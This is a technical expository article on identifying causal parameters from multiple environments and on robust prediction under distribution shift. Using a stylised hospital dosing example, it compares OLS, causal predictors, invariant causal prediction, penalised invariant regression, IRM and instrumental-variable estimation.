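# Identifying causal parameters from multiple environments, and what this implies for prediction under new distribution shifts

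## Environments, causal models and prediction under shift

Multi-environment causal inference is a field of statistics and machine learning that compares data gathered under different conditions to learn about cause and effect. A single dataset shows which variables vary together but seldom shows why. For example, patients on a high dose of a stimulant may have fast heart rates because the drug raises heart rate, or because doctors give higher doses to patients who are already sicker. If several hospitals set doses by different rules, comparing them can help separate these explanations. The comparison also matters for prediction, because people who fit a model to records from a few hospitals usually want to use it in others, where the rules may differ again.

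The link between causes and stable prediction goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realised in 1943 that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the causes. Bühlmann (2018) notes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that inferring causes from stable relationships received attention only from about 2016, when large datasets had made stability much easier to check.

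### Environments, interventions and hidden confounders

An environment is a condition under which data are collected, with its own probability distribution. Bühlmann's examples are ten countries and successive blocks of time in an economic series. In both cases, we also care about environments outside the data, including all the other countries and future economic conditions. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) uses data on intensive-care patients in several hospitals to predict heart rates 48 hours after admission in a new hospital. The new hospital's covariates (the measurements used for prediction) are available immediately, but its heart rates are not known until two days later.

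A structural causal model makes precise what may differ between environments and what may not. It is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, take an illustration from genetics, where X is the activity of one gene, Y the activity of another, and H the activity of a third gene that nobody measured and that regulates both. Their numerical example has this form:

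H = ε_H

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

The three ε terms are independent noise with variance 1, and A is an outside influence that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The equations are causal, so if an experimenter raises X by one unit, Y rises by one unit on average, but changing Y has no effect on X.

H is a hidden confounder, meaning an unmeasured variable that affects both the covariate and the outcome. Its presence misleads ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear predictor with the smallest average squared error. In this example OLS gives X a coefficient of about 1.66, although the true effect is 1. A high value of X is partly a sign of a high H, and H raises Y through its own route. (Machine-learning researchers call the general procedure, fitting any model to the smallest average loss on the pooled training data, empirical risk minimisation or ERM.)

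An intervention changes one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Knocking out a gene replaces its equation with a constant. A shift intervention keeps the equation but adds some amount to the variable, which also affects the variables downstream. Adding 1.8 to X in the example above raises Y by 1.8 on average and does not change H.

A parameter is identifiable if the training distributions determine it uniquely. The coefficient 1 is not identifiable from the means, variances and covariance of X and Y in a single environment, because a model with a coefficient of 1.66 and no confounder would give the same values. More patients or cells from the same environment would not help.

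### A linear model in which only the covariates shift

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, state a compact linear model that covers examples like these. In every environment,

X = A + η

Y = β*ᵀX + ξ

Here X is the vector of covariates and Y is the outcome. The causal parameter β* is the vector of coefficients with which the covariates directly affect the outcome, and β*ᵀX is the sum of the covariates weighted by those coefficients. A is the shift. The noise terms η and ξ have mean zero and are independent of A, but they may be correlated with each other. Only the distribution of A changes between environments, while β* and the joint distribution of η and ξ stay fixed. In one training environment, called the reference environment, A = 0.

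Kostin and colleagues convert a structural causal model to this form by solving the linear equations for X and sorting the terms. Everything an intervention contributed to X goes into A, and everything else, including the hidden confounder's contribution, goes into η. The confounder's effect on the outcome goes into ξ, together with the outcome's own noise. In the gene example, η is H + ε_X and ξ is 2H + ε_Y, so their covariance is 2 because they share H. The confounding covariance c is the vector of these covariances, one for each covariate. Covariates that are effects of Y rather than causes also make η and ξ correlated, and the same algebra covers them.

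The model rules out interventions on the outcome and on the hidden confounder. So it covers a hospital with a different dosing rule, but not one that admits sicker patients if nobody has recorded how sick they are.

A shift that changes the distribution of X can also change the distribution of Y given X, even when the equation for Y stays the same. Many methods for shifted data assume that the distribution of Y given X does not change, an assumption known as covariate shift. Under the linear model, this assumption holds if η and ξ are independent, but it can fail if they are correlated.

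### The running example

In an example with two covariates and no intercept, β* = (1, 1). The two components of η are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Cov(η) is the identity matrix I. The confounding covariance is c = (0.5, 0.5), and Var(ξ) = 1.

A stylised hospital example produces exactly these numbers. Let Y be a patient's heart rate, X1 the dose of a stimulant and X2 body temperature, all in convenient units and measured as deviations from the reference hospital's averages. A one-unit increase in either covariate raises heart rate by one unit. In the reference hospital, doctors set the dose according to the severity of the illness, which they judge but don't record, so X1 equals severity. Body temperature likewise equals the degree of inflammation, which is also unrecorded. Severity and inflammation are independent with variance 1, and a one-unit increase in either also raises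 heart rate by half a unit through routes other than the drug or the fever. Pure noise with variance 0.5 also affects heart rate. The term ξ is then half the severity plus half the inflammation plus the pure noise, and its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.

Now consider a patient with a dose of 2 and an average temperature. In the reference hospital, this dose implies a severity of 2, so the expected heart rate is 3, with 2 from the drug and 1 from the severity. A second hospital adds two units to every patient's dose. For a patient there with the same dose and temperature, the implied severity is 0, so the expected heart rate is 2. The correct predictions differ even though the covariates and the drug's effect are the same, because the same dose implies a different hidden severity in each hospital.

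If the second hospital instead adds random variation with variance 1 to its severity-based doses, the slope also changes. Severity then accounts for only half of the variance in dose, and regressing heart rate on dose and temperature in that hospital gives dose a coefficient of 1.25, compared with 1.5 in the reference hospital. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes more generally that, with hidden confounding, OLS coefficients can vary between environments even though the causal coefficients do not, so methods that search for causes by looking for stable regression coefficients need a different principle.

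The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there, in this case the expected squared error. For a linear predictor with coefficients b, it follows from the model that

R(b) = (β* − b)ᵀ(Σ + M)(β* − b) + 2(β* − b)ᵀc + Var(ξ)

where Σ is Cov(η) and M is the second-moment matrix of the shift, E[AAᵀ]. Kostin and colleagues derive the same expression with M as an upper limit on future shifts. Nothing about A matters except its second moment, which for a single covariate is the squared mean plus the variance. A fixed rise of two units and a random shift with mean zero and variance 4 therefore count as equally strong.

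In the reference environment, where M is zero, the OLS coefficients β* + Σ⁻¹c = (1.5, 1.5) have the lowest risk. Their prediction error is ξ − 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂, which has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the hospital story, OLS recovers severity and inflammation perfectly from dose and temperature, and only the pure noise remains. The causal predictor, with coefficients (1, 1), leaves all of ξ unexplained and has risk 1. This is twice the risk of OLS on data like those from the reference hospital, even though the causal coefficients correctly describe what the drug does.

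If the shift A₁ acts on X1 alone and has second moment γ, the OLS error gains an extra term −0.5A₁, because OLS predicts as if the added dose reflected added severity. The shift is independent of the noise, so the OLS risk becomes 0.5 + 0.25γ. The causal predictor's risk stays at 1.

| Predictor | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS from the reference environment, (1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
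| Causal predictor, (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two lines cross at γ = 2. When γ is below 2, predicting with the true causal effects is less accurate than predicting with a naive regression.

### Why the causal predictor has constant risk, and what it costs

The constancy takes one line to prove. Subtract the causal prediction from the outcome and what remains is

Y − β*ᵀX = ξ

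The shift A does not appear on the right-hand side, and the distribution of ξ is the same in every environment. The risk of the causal predictor is therefore Var(ξ) for covariate shifts of any direction and strength. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a linear structural model with hidden confounders and additive shifts, and notes that constant risk is special to this kind of model. Constant risk also requires that the shifts do not act on the outcome or the confounder. In Bühlmann's informal version of the conditions, the environment must not act directly on Y or change the mechanism between X and Y.

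If the covariates can shift without limit in every direction, the causal parameter β* is the only choice with a finite worst-case risk. Any other predictor has the wrong coefficients in some direction, and a large enough shift in that direction makes its error arbitrarily large. Bühlmann uses this to redefine the causal parameter as the solution of a prediction problem, that of minimising the largest risk over all environments that satisfy his two conditions.

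In exchange for that protection, the causal predictor has a higher risk than OLS in the reference environment. The difference is cᵀΣ⁻¹c, which is 0.5 in the running example. It is the part of the outcome's variance that the covariates predict only because they are correlated with hidden confounders. Without confounding, the difference is zero and OLS recovers β* in the reference environment. The stronger the confounding, the larger the difference, and the larger the shift has to be before the causal predictor has a lower risk than OLS.

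Other published examples behave the same way. In the gene equations of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal coefficient has an expected squared error of 5 under any shift of X. The OLS coefficient of 1.66 has an error of about 3.2 plus 0.44 times the squared shift, so the two errors are equal at a shift of two units. At the paper's shift of 1.8, OLS still has slightly lower error, and some coefficients between the two have lower error than either. Shen and colleagues give an example with one covariate, a true coefficient of 2, unit variances and a confounding covariance of 0.5. Under their equations, the errors are equal when the shift has second moment 1. This is half the value in the running example, because with one covariate there is only half as much confounding that OLS can use for prediction.

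For linear models without hidden confounding, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) finds that large additive shifts divide candidate predictors into stable ones, whose risk does not change, and unstable ones, whose risk is large. This makes it easy to tell good predictors from bad ones with a little data from the new environment.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study the opposite case, where predictors restricted to causes do worse than ERM, as they often do on real data. In their example, the outcome is the sum of an observed cause, an unobserved cause and noise. Another covariate does not cause the outcome but carries information about the unobserved cause, so it serves as a proxy. On unperturbed data, the observed cause alone gives a risk of 2, and adding the proxy reduces it to 1.5. Extra noise in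 the proxy with variance δ² raises that risk by 0.25δ², so the advantage disappears at δ² = 2. (The match with the running example is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.) They conclude that no fixed set of covariates is best for every shift.

The effect of a shift on OLS depends on its direction as well as its size. When both covariates of the running example shift, the extra OLS error is −0.5(A₁ + A₂). If a hospital raises doses by two units and lowers temperatures by two units, the extra error is zero and the OLS risk stays at 0.5. If it instead raises both by two units, a shift of the same size, the OLS risk rises to 4.5. The claim that OLS is fragile under distribution shift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which shifts are meant.

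### Recovering β* and choosing a predictor

Analysts usually specify the shifts of interest by fixing a set of test distributions, and judge a predictor by its robust risk, which is its largest risk over that set. If the set contains every shift of X1 with second moment up to 4, the robust risk is 1.5 for OLS and 1 for the causal predictor. The bound γ on the size of the shifts is called the shift strength. The analyst has to supply it, using knowledge of the application or data on the covariates in the new environment.

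The causal predictor has the lower robust risk of these two, but it is not the best predictor for that set. A predictor with coefficients (1, 1.5) does better, using the causal coefficient for the dose and the confounded one for the temperature. Its error is ξ − 0.5η₂, which has variance 0.75 and is unaffected by shifts in X1. Its risk is therefore as stable as the causal predictor's under shifts of the dose, and three quarters as large. This predictor does not use the dose's earlier association with severity, but it still uses the temperature's association with inflammation, which remains valid as long as nobody interferes with temperatures.

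When γ is finite, one can do slightly better still. Kostin and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest robust risk is β* + (Σ + M)⁻¹c, where M is the upper limit on the shifts. At γ = 2, where OLS and the causal predictor both have a risk of 1, this predictor has coefficients of about (1.17, 1.5) and a risk of about 0.67. If only the dose shifts, the causal predictor is not optimal at any γ.

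Whether the training environments determine β* is therefore a separate question from which predictor has the lowest robust risk for a stated set of shifts. Someone who wants to know what will happen if a hospital changes its dosing rule needs β*, but forecasting heart rate accurately in the next hospital may not require it, and using it may make the forecasts less accurate.

β* can be identifiable and still be a poor predictor. Suppose the training hospitals differ in both dose and temperature, in ways that span the whole covariate space. Then β* is identifiable in this model, and showing this does not require *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming*.

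*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) shows that when environments differ in their means, β* and the confounding covariance are identifiable if the environments' average covariate vectors span the space. It also shows that, with confounding, the right prediction in a new environment generally differs from the causal one, so β* alone is not enough to compute it. The right prediction can be computed from β*, the confounding covariance and the distribution of the covariates in the new environment.

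The reverse case is more common in practice. Suppose the training data come from the reference hospital and one other hospital, which changed only its doses. The dose change shifts the heart rate by the first coefficient times the size of the change, so the data fix that coefficient at 1. Temperature never moved independently of inflammation, so the data cannot separate its effect from the confounding. Both hospitals' data are consistent with an effect of 1 and a confounding covariance of 0.5, with an effect of 1.5 and no confounding of temperature if Var(ξ) is 0.75, and with an effect of zero and a confounding covariance of 1.5 if Var(ξ) is 3. The causal parameter is therefore partially identified, meaning that the training distributions only narrow it down to a set of values. Here the set contains every pair whose first coefficient is 1.

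In the linear model, the dose axis is called the seen direction because the training data contained a shift along it, and the temperature axis is an unseen direction. When only the dose shifts, each predictor has the same risk under every model in the set, so the best predictor for such shifts is known exactly, although β* is not. Shen and colleagues state more generally that causal identification needs stronger assumptions than robust prediction does, and Berarducci and colleagues also treat robustness and causality as separate goals.

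The agreement ends when a new hospital shifts temperatures by an amount with second moment γ′. The predictor (1, 1.5) keeps its risk of 0.75 if the true effect of temperature is 1.5, but its risk is 0.75 + 0.25γ′ if the effect is 1 and 0.75 + 2.25γ′ if the effect is zero. All three effects fit the training data equally well, so the robust risk is itself only partially identified. Kostin and colleagues therefore define the worst-case robust risk as the largest robust risk over all causal models that fit the training distributions. It is finite only if the analyst can bound the size of the unknown effect.

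## Finding direct causes from relationships that stay the same

Suppose doctors in the running example choose doses without regard to severity, and temperatures are unrelated to anything else that affects heart rate. Then there is no hidden confounding, and OLS on dose and temperature gives the causal coefficients (1, 1) in every hospital.

We now have to decide which covariates to put into the regression. Hospital records also contain effects of a fast heart rate, such as the number of alarms from the bedside monitor. Alarms predict heart rate well, so including them in the regression gives them a large coefficient and biases the coefficients of dose and temperature. Data from one hospital generally do not show whether the alarms are a cause or an effect of heart rate.

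Data from several hospitals can help identify the direct causes of an outcome. A set of covariates is invariant if the distribution of the outcome given those covariates is the same in every hospital. If the equation for the outcome is the same in every hospital, then all of the outcome's direct causes (its parents in a causal graph) together form an invariant set. We can therefore search for invariant sets and try to infer the direct causes from them.

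### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a procedure. It tests every subset of the covariates for invariance, including the empty set, and reports only the covariates that belong to every subset that passes.

The faster of the two tests pools all the data, regresses the outcome on the covariates in the set, and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the others. A t-test compares the means and an F-test compares the variances, with a correction for the number of environments. The set fails if the combined p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05. The slower test fits the regression on all but one environment and checks its predictions on the one left out.

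*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* points out that some changes between environments do not show up in the residuals. For example, if a centred covariate has slope 1 in one environment and −1 in another of the same size, the pooled slope is zero, and the residuals can have the same mean and variance in both environments.

With dose and temperature as the only covariates, there are four sets to test. If a second hospital adds two units to every dose, average heart rate rises by two, so the empty set fails. It also rises by two among patients with any given temperature, so temperature alone fails. Dose alone passes, because what remains after subtracting the dose is temperature plus noise, which has the same distribution in both hospitals. The two covariates together also pass. Dose is the only covariate in both passing sets, so the procedure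 reports dose and leaves temperature undecided. With data from a third hospital that raises temperatures, dose alone would fail too, and the procedure would report both covariates.

| Set tested | Second hospital identical to the first | Second hospital raises doses | Second raises doses, third raises temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | passes | fails | fails |
| Dose | passes | passes | fails |
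| Temperature | passes | fails | fails |
| Dose and temperature | passes | passes | passes |
| Reported causes | none | dose | dose and temperature |

Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable the procedure reports is a direct cause. The true set of causes is one of the sets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the true set passes, the intersection of the accepted sets, which the procedure reports, contains only direct causes. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from this intersection. The procedure runs 2^p tests for p covariates, but it needs no correction for the number of tests because the guarantee depends only on the test of the true set. The union of the confidence regions from all accepted sets is a confidence region for the causal coefficients, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α.

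The analyst does not need to know which variables differ between environments or how. They can even create environments by splitting a single dataset, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the outcome. For example, they could split patients by year of admission, but not by number of alarms.

The guarantee requires that no environment changes the outcome's equation. When one does, *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that classification may still be possible if part of the relationship stays fixed. In one example, the label affects a covariate whose mean, given the label and one other covariate, is the same in every environment. The affected covariate's average in the new environment, given the other covariate, can then be used to recover the label probabilities without any labelled data from that environment.

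### Why the answer can be empty

The guarantee limits false discoveries but not how many true causes the procedure misses. With a single environment, or several identical ones, the empty set passes the invariance test, so the procedure returns no causes.

The same can happen even when experimenters intervene on every cause. Peters and colleagues give an example that, with the variables renumbered, has these equations:

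X1 = ε₁

X2 = −X1 + ε₂

Y = X1 + X2 + ε_Y

In the graph, X1 points to X2, and both point to Y. For example, X1 could be a drug that raises heart rate (Y) directly but also lowers temperature (X2), which lowers heart rate by the same amount. The first environment has no intervention, the second holds X1 at 0, and the third holds X2 at 0. Y equals ε₂ + ε_Y in the first two environments and ε₁ + ε_Y in the third. If ε₁ and ε₂ have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments, and the procedure finds no direct causes.

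The interventions don't help because they hold each covariate at its usual average. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure can identify every direct cause if each covariate has its own experiment that holds it at a value other than that average. Changing the noise in each covariate separately also works, and so does a single extra environment that randomly rescales the noise in all of them.

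These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. If the causes influence one another, a single intervention can be enough. Suppose doctors in both hospitals give one extra unit of the drug for each degree of fever, and the second hospital again adds two units to every dose. A patient with a given dose then has a lower expected temperature in the second hospital, so the relationship between dose and heart rate differs between the hospitals. Dose alone therefore fails the test, and only dose and temperature together pass. Peters and colleagues show more generally that if all the other causes directly affect one cause, a single intervention on that cause identifies the whole set, except for coincidental values of the coefficients.

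### The smallest invariant set

The direct causes are rarely the only invariant set, even when the environments are very different. For example, dose, temperature and a patient's bed number together are an invariant set, because the bed number has nothing to do with heart rate and adds no information once the dose and temperature are known. The same holds for any covariate that is not an effect of the outcome. Even an indirect cause adds no information once all the direct causes are in the set.

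*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes all the invariant sets under two conditions on the environments. "Parent activation" requires that the outcome's distribution given any set that omits a direct cause differ between at least two environments. "Descendant activation" requires the same of any set that contains a direct or indirect effect of the outcome. If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect of the outcome. The direct causes are then the unique smallest invariant set, and intersecting all the invariant sets recovers them.

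In the hospital example, parent activation fails when only doses differ, because dose alone is then an invariant set. Descendant activation fails if every monitor has the same settings, because the set of dose and temperature then stays invariant when the alarms are added.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its conditions, which together state that no other set is invariant. Patel acknowledges that the required diversity is not derived from the graph. Separating the conditions is still useful because they fail for different reasons. For example, if heart rate has a ceiling, a large increase in dose may push patients so close to it that changes in temperature no longer matter. Parent activation can then fail even though the experimenters shifted every cause.

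Patel's method compares conditional distributions using kernels, similarity functions that allow a comparison without a formula for the relationship. It applies the same criterion as invariant causal prediction, so it identifies no more. In simulations with eight covariates and three direct causes, the test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added an irrelevant covariate to the causes, as the theory predicts, though each figure comes from only eight random models. The test accepted the set of three causes and rejected all smaller sets in 38% of the models with 500 observations and in 88% with 2,000.

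The simulations also show that a valid test is hard to build. Strong interventions help identification, but they also move environments into different regions of covariate space. If a test adjusts only roughly for the covariates, this separation can look like a change in the relationship. At a nominal error rate of 5%, two plausible designs rejected the true causes in 49% and 100% of simulations with a linear mechanism. The design that Patel adopted rejected them in 6% to 9%, depending on the mechanism. The guarantee of Peters and colleagues depends on the test of the true set, so it no longer holds if that test is badly calibrated. In one experiment with 1,000 covariates and 1,000 observations, taking the intersection of the accepted sets still produced 0.38 false causes on average.

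### Fitting coefficients and invariance together

Instead of testing sets one by one, one can build the requirement of invariance into the regression. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, choose the coefficients b that minimise

mean over environments of E[(Y − bᵀX)²] + λ · Σ_j (mean over environments of (E[(Y − bᵀX)Xⱼ])²)

where the sum runs only over covariates with a nonzero coefficient. The first term is the average risk. The second is a penalty with weight λ. It is zero if, in every environment, the prediction error is uncorrelated with each covariate that the predictor uses. The causal predictor meets this requirement. Its error is correlated with the alarms, but since it doesn't use them, there is no penalty. The risk term prevents the method from choosing b = 0, which also has no penalty.

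Their two-covariate example can describe the hospitals. The dose has variance 0.5, heart rate equals the dose plus noise with variance 0.5, and the alarm measure equals s times heart rate plus noise with variance 1, where s depends on how each hospital sets its monitors. If s is 1 in one hospital and 2 in the other, OLS on the pooled data gives coefficients of 0.53 for the dose and 0.32 for the alarm measure. The OLS predictor's average risk is 0.26, about half the causal predictor's 0.5.

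The OLS errors are uncorrelated with dose and alarms on average, but the correlations are positive in one hospital and negative in the other. This gives a penalty of about 0.017 before it is multiplied by λ. Once λ exceeds about 17, no predictor that uses the alarms does better on the combined objective than the causal one. The closer the two values of s are, the larger λ has to be. Fan and colleagues show that the required λ grows roughly with the square of (s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂).

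The method needs a heterogeneity condition: for every set of covariates that contains a spurious one, the best linear coefficients must differ between at least two environments. A covariate is spurious if the causal predictor's error is correlated with it on average over the environments. Fan and colleagues explain the condition with pictures of cows and camels, where the background is the spurious covariate. If camels stand on sand and cows on grass in 90% of the pictures in one dataset and 60% in the other, the difference is easy to use. If the shares are 90% and 89%, the method needs much more data.

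Different values of s do not always satisfy the condition. If s is 2 in one hospital and 0.5 in the other, regressing heart rate on alarms alone gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both. Average heart rate given the alarms is then as stable as average heart rate given the dose, and Fan and colleagues note that their criterion cannot identify which one is the cause. But the risk with alarms alone is 0.2 in the first hospital and 0.8 in the second, while the risk with dose alone is 0.5 in both. Peters and colleagues assume that the noise in the outcome has the same distribution everywhere, so their procedure can use this difference in risk to reject the alarms. Fan and colleagues allow the noise to differ between environments, so under their assumptions unequal risks are not evidence against the alarms.

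On the other hand, the heterogeneity condition does not require any environment to disturb the causes. If two hospitals differ only in their monitor settings, heart rate has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes the invariance test and invariant causal prediction returns no causes. The penalised regression identifies the dose, because the differences between hospitals rule out the alarms and including the dose reduces the prediction risk. But when the environments are too similar, it returns a predictor that may contain spurious covariates, without warning, rather than an empty answer.

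When the condition holds, two environments can be enough. With p covariates, n observations in each of E environments and a suitable λ, Fan and colleagues bound the estimation error by a quantity of order √(p/(nE)) + p/n. If E is not too large, the bound matches the rate of ordinary regression on data without spurious covariates.

### The cost of searching

Bühlmann notes that, in the worst case, the procedure has to go through all subsets of the covariates. Twenty covariates have about a million subsets, and thirty have about a billion. The procedure of Peters and colleagues can stop early if the empty set passes, or if the sets that have passed share no covariate, because the answer is then already empty. A nonempty answer requires the full search. If the analyst assumes that at most s of the p covariates are causes, the number of tests grows like p to the power s. The analyst can also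 first select a smaller group of covariates with an ordinary regression method such as the lasso and search only within that group, but this is safe only if the selection keeps all the causes.

The penalised regression of Fan and colleagues has the same problem, because its penalty depends on which coefficients are zero. They describe an approximation that replaces the yes-or-no choice about each coefficient with a continuous one, which allows gradient descent, and test it with 70 covariates. The approximation is not guaranteed to find the best predictor.

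Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share a nontrivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every pair of environments. Ordinary linear regression on the same data takes polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and the paper also gives an efficient estimator that works under additional assumptions.

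For linear models, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) instead requires both the OLS coefficients for a set and the resulting risk to be the same in every environment, and scores each set by how far it departs from this. In the example with s equal to 2 and 0.5, alarms alone would meet the coefficient requirement but not the risk requirement.

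The search gives each covariate a variable that is 1 if the covariate is in the set and 0 otherwise. If these variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex and easy to solve, and its solution bounds how good any set in a large group can be. If the bound is worse than the best set found so far, the algorithm discards the group without examining its members. If the algorithm stops early, the remaining bounds show how far the current answer could be from the best one. The number of groups can still grow exponentially, so this does not contradict the hardness result.

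If the environments are different enough to identify all the causes, the paper uses this search to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for lack of invariance, much as Fan and colleagues do. Otherwise, it takes each covariate in turn and looks for the most invariant set that excludes it. If even that set is clearly not invariant, every invariant set must contain the covariate, so the covariate is a cause. This gives the same kind of protection against false causes as invariant causal prediction, though only approximately in finite samples.

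### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching for subsets makes sense only if the causes are among the recorded covariates. In a photograph, no single pixel is a cause of the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), therefore proposed to learn a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw inputs into new features, together with a predictor w that uses those features. They minimise the total risk over the training environments,

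Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every environment e

The constraint requires the same w to be the best possible use of the features in every environment. It is too hard to impose directly on a neural network, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. The representation now produces the prediction itself, w is the number 1, and the objective is

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)²]

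The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk. For squared error, this means E[(Y − Φ)Φ] = 0, which is a single equation for each environment. The penalty of Fan and colleagues imposes a separate equation for each covariate the predictor uses.

With few environments, a predictor that relies on spurious covariates can satisfy all the IRM equations. In the hospitals with s = 1 and s = 2, one such predictor has a coefficient of −2/7 on the dose and 3/7 on the alarms. The best scaling factor for its output is 1 in both hospitals, and its average risk is 0.5, the same as the causal predictor's. IRM therefore doesn't favor the causal predictor, even though the spurious one has the wrong sign on the dose. In a new hospital where alarms are unrelated to heart rate (s = 0), the causal predictor's risk is still 0.5, while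 the spurious predictor's is about 1.5. Adding a training hospital with s = 3 would rule out the spurious predictor.

For linear models, the guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of covariates and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps). If r is 1, this means at least 2d environments. Fan and colleagues describe the requirement more loosely as at least d environments and call it impractical.

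Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM can choose the wrong predictor when there are too few training environments. Their inputs mix Gaussian features that have a stable relationship with the label and ones whose relationship with it changes between environments. If the number of training environments is at most the number of changing features, some linear representation that uses the changing features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor. For nonlinear representations, they constructed a predictor whose IRMv1 penalty is close to zero but which behaves like ERM on almost all data from a new environment, if that environment is far enough from the training ones.

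Adding environments does not always solve the problem. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found failures caused by the simplification in IRMv1. In their simplest setting, the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 and X2 are copies of Y with errors, and only X2's error rate changes between environments.

Suppose X1 is wrong 10% of the time, and X2 is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. With squared error, the best predictor that uses only X1 is 0.8·X1, which has a risk of 0.36. The predictor 0.625·X1 + 0.33·X2 also satisfies the IRMv1 equation and has lower risks, about 0.30 and 0.33, so the IRMv1 objective favours it. This predictor satisfies the equation whatever the error rate of X2, so adding more environments would not exclude it.

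In a new environment where X2 is wrong 90% of the time, this predictor's risk rises to about 0.76, while that of OLS on the pooled training data rises to about 0.61, so IRMv1 does worse here than the method it was meant to improve on. The original IRM constraint would exclude this predictor, because its output reveals both X1 and X2, and the best prediction from the two differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM can choose a poor predictor even when it finds the right invariance, and that it is very sensitive to sampling error.

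Several proposed fixes add a requirement that the original penalty lacked. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) penalises differences in risk between environments. This would penalise both of the bad predictors above, whose risks differ between environments (0.71 and 0.29 in the hospital example, 0.30 and 0.33 in the other). But it can also penalise the causal predictor if the outcome is noisier in some environments than in others. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) also limits how much information the representation may carry. It proves that this fixes some of the failures in linear classification when the stable features contain all the available information about the label.

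More recent work also casts doubt on IRMv1 as a way to find causes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming* repeats the criticism that IRM does not generally recover the direct causes even in linear models, and adds that its training can be sensitive to the starting point and settings. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 covariates and four direct causes, a linear version of IRMv1 selected none of the true causes at any sample size from 250 to 2,000. With 2,000 observations, linear invariant causal prediction found half of them on average and selected no false ones.

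## Recovering causal effects when hidden confounding stays the same

With hidden confounding, even the true causes of an outcome can fail the invariance tests of the previous section. In the running example, the same dose implies a different hidden severity once a hospital changes its dosing rule, so dose and temperature together are no longer an invariant set.

Under hidden confounding, more data do not make the confidence intervals from invariant causal prediction more reliable. In *Causal Dantzig*, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) simulated two covariates and an outcome that shared five hidden confounders. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient 92% of the time with 50 observations, but only 30% of the time with 1,000, even after excluding the runs in which it correctly rejected every set of covariates.

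However, if the confounding is the same in every environment, we can remove it without measuring it. It contributes the same amount to a given average in each hospital, so subtracting one hospital's average from another's cancels it. The remaining difference comes from the shift, which affects the outcome only through the covariates.

### Comparing means

Averaging the outcome equation Y = β*ᵀX + ξ over the patients of one hospital gives E[Y] = β*ᵀE[X] + E[ξ]. The last term is zero in the model, and it would cancel in any case as long as it was the same everywhere. Subtracting the reference environment (subscript 0) from another environment e leaves

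E_e[Y] − E_0[Y] = β*ᵀ(E_e[X] − E_0[X])

In the second hospital, which adds two units to every dose, the average dose and average heart rate are both 2 higher than in the reference hospital, and the average temperature is the same. So 2β*₁ = 2, and β*₁ = 1. OLS in the reference hospital gave the dose a coefficient of 1.5.

This is instrumental-variable estimation, with the environment as the instrument. An instrument is a variable that is associated with the covariates, is independent of the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the covariates. Here the instrument is the hospital that a patient attends, so patients must be equally ill in both hospitals, and the second hospital must not change heart rates by another route, such as a calmer ward. Zou, Li and Lin (2026), in *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding*, point out that we generally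 cannot use data to test either requirement.

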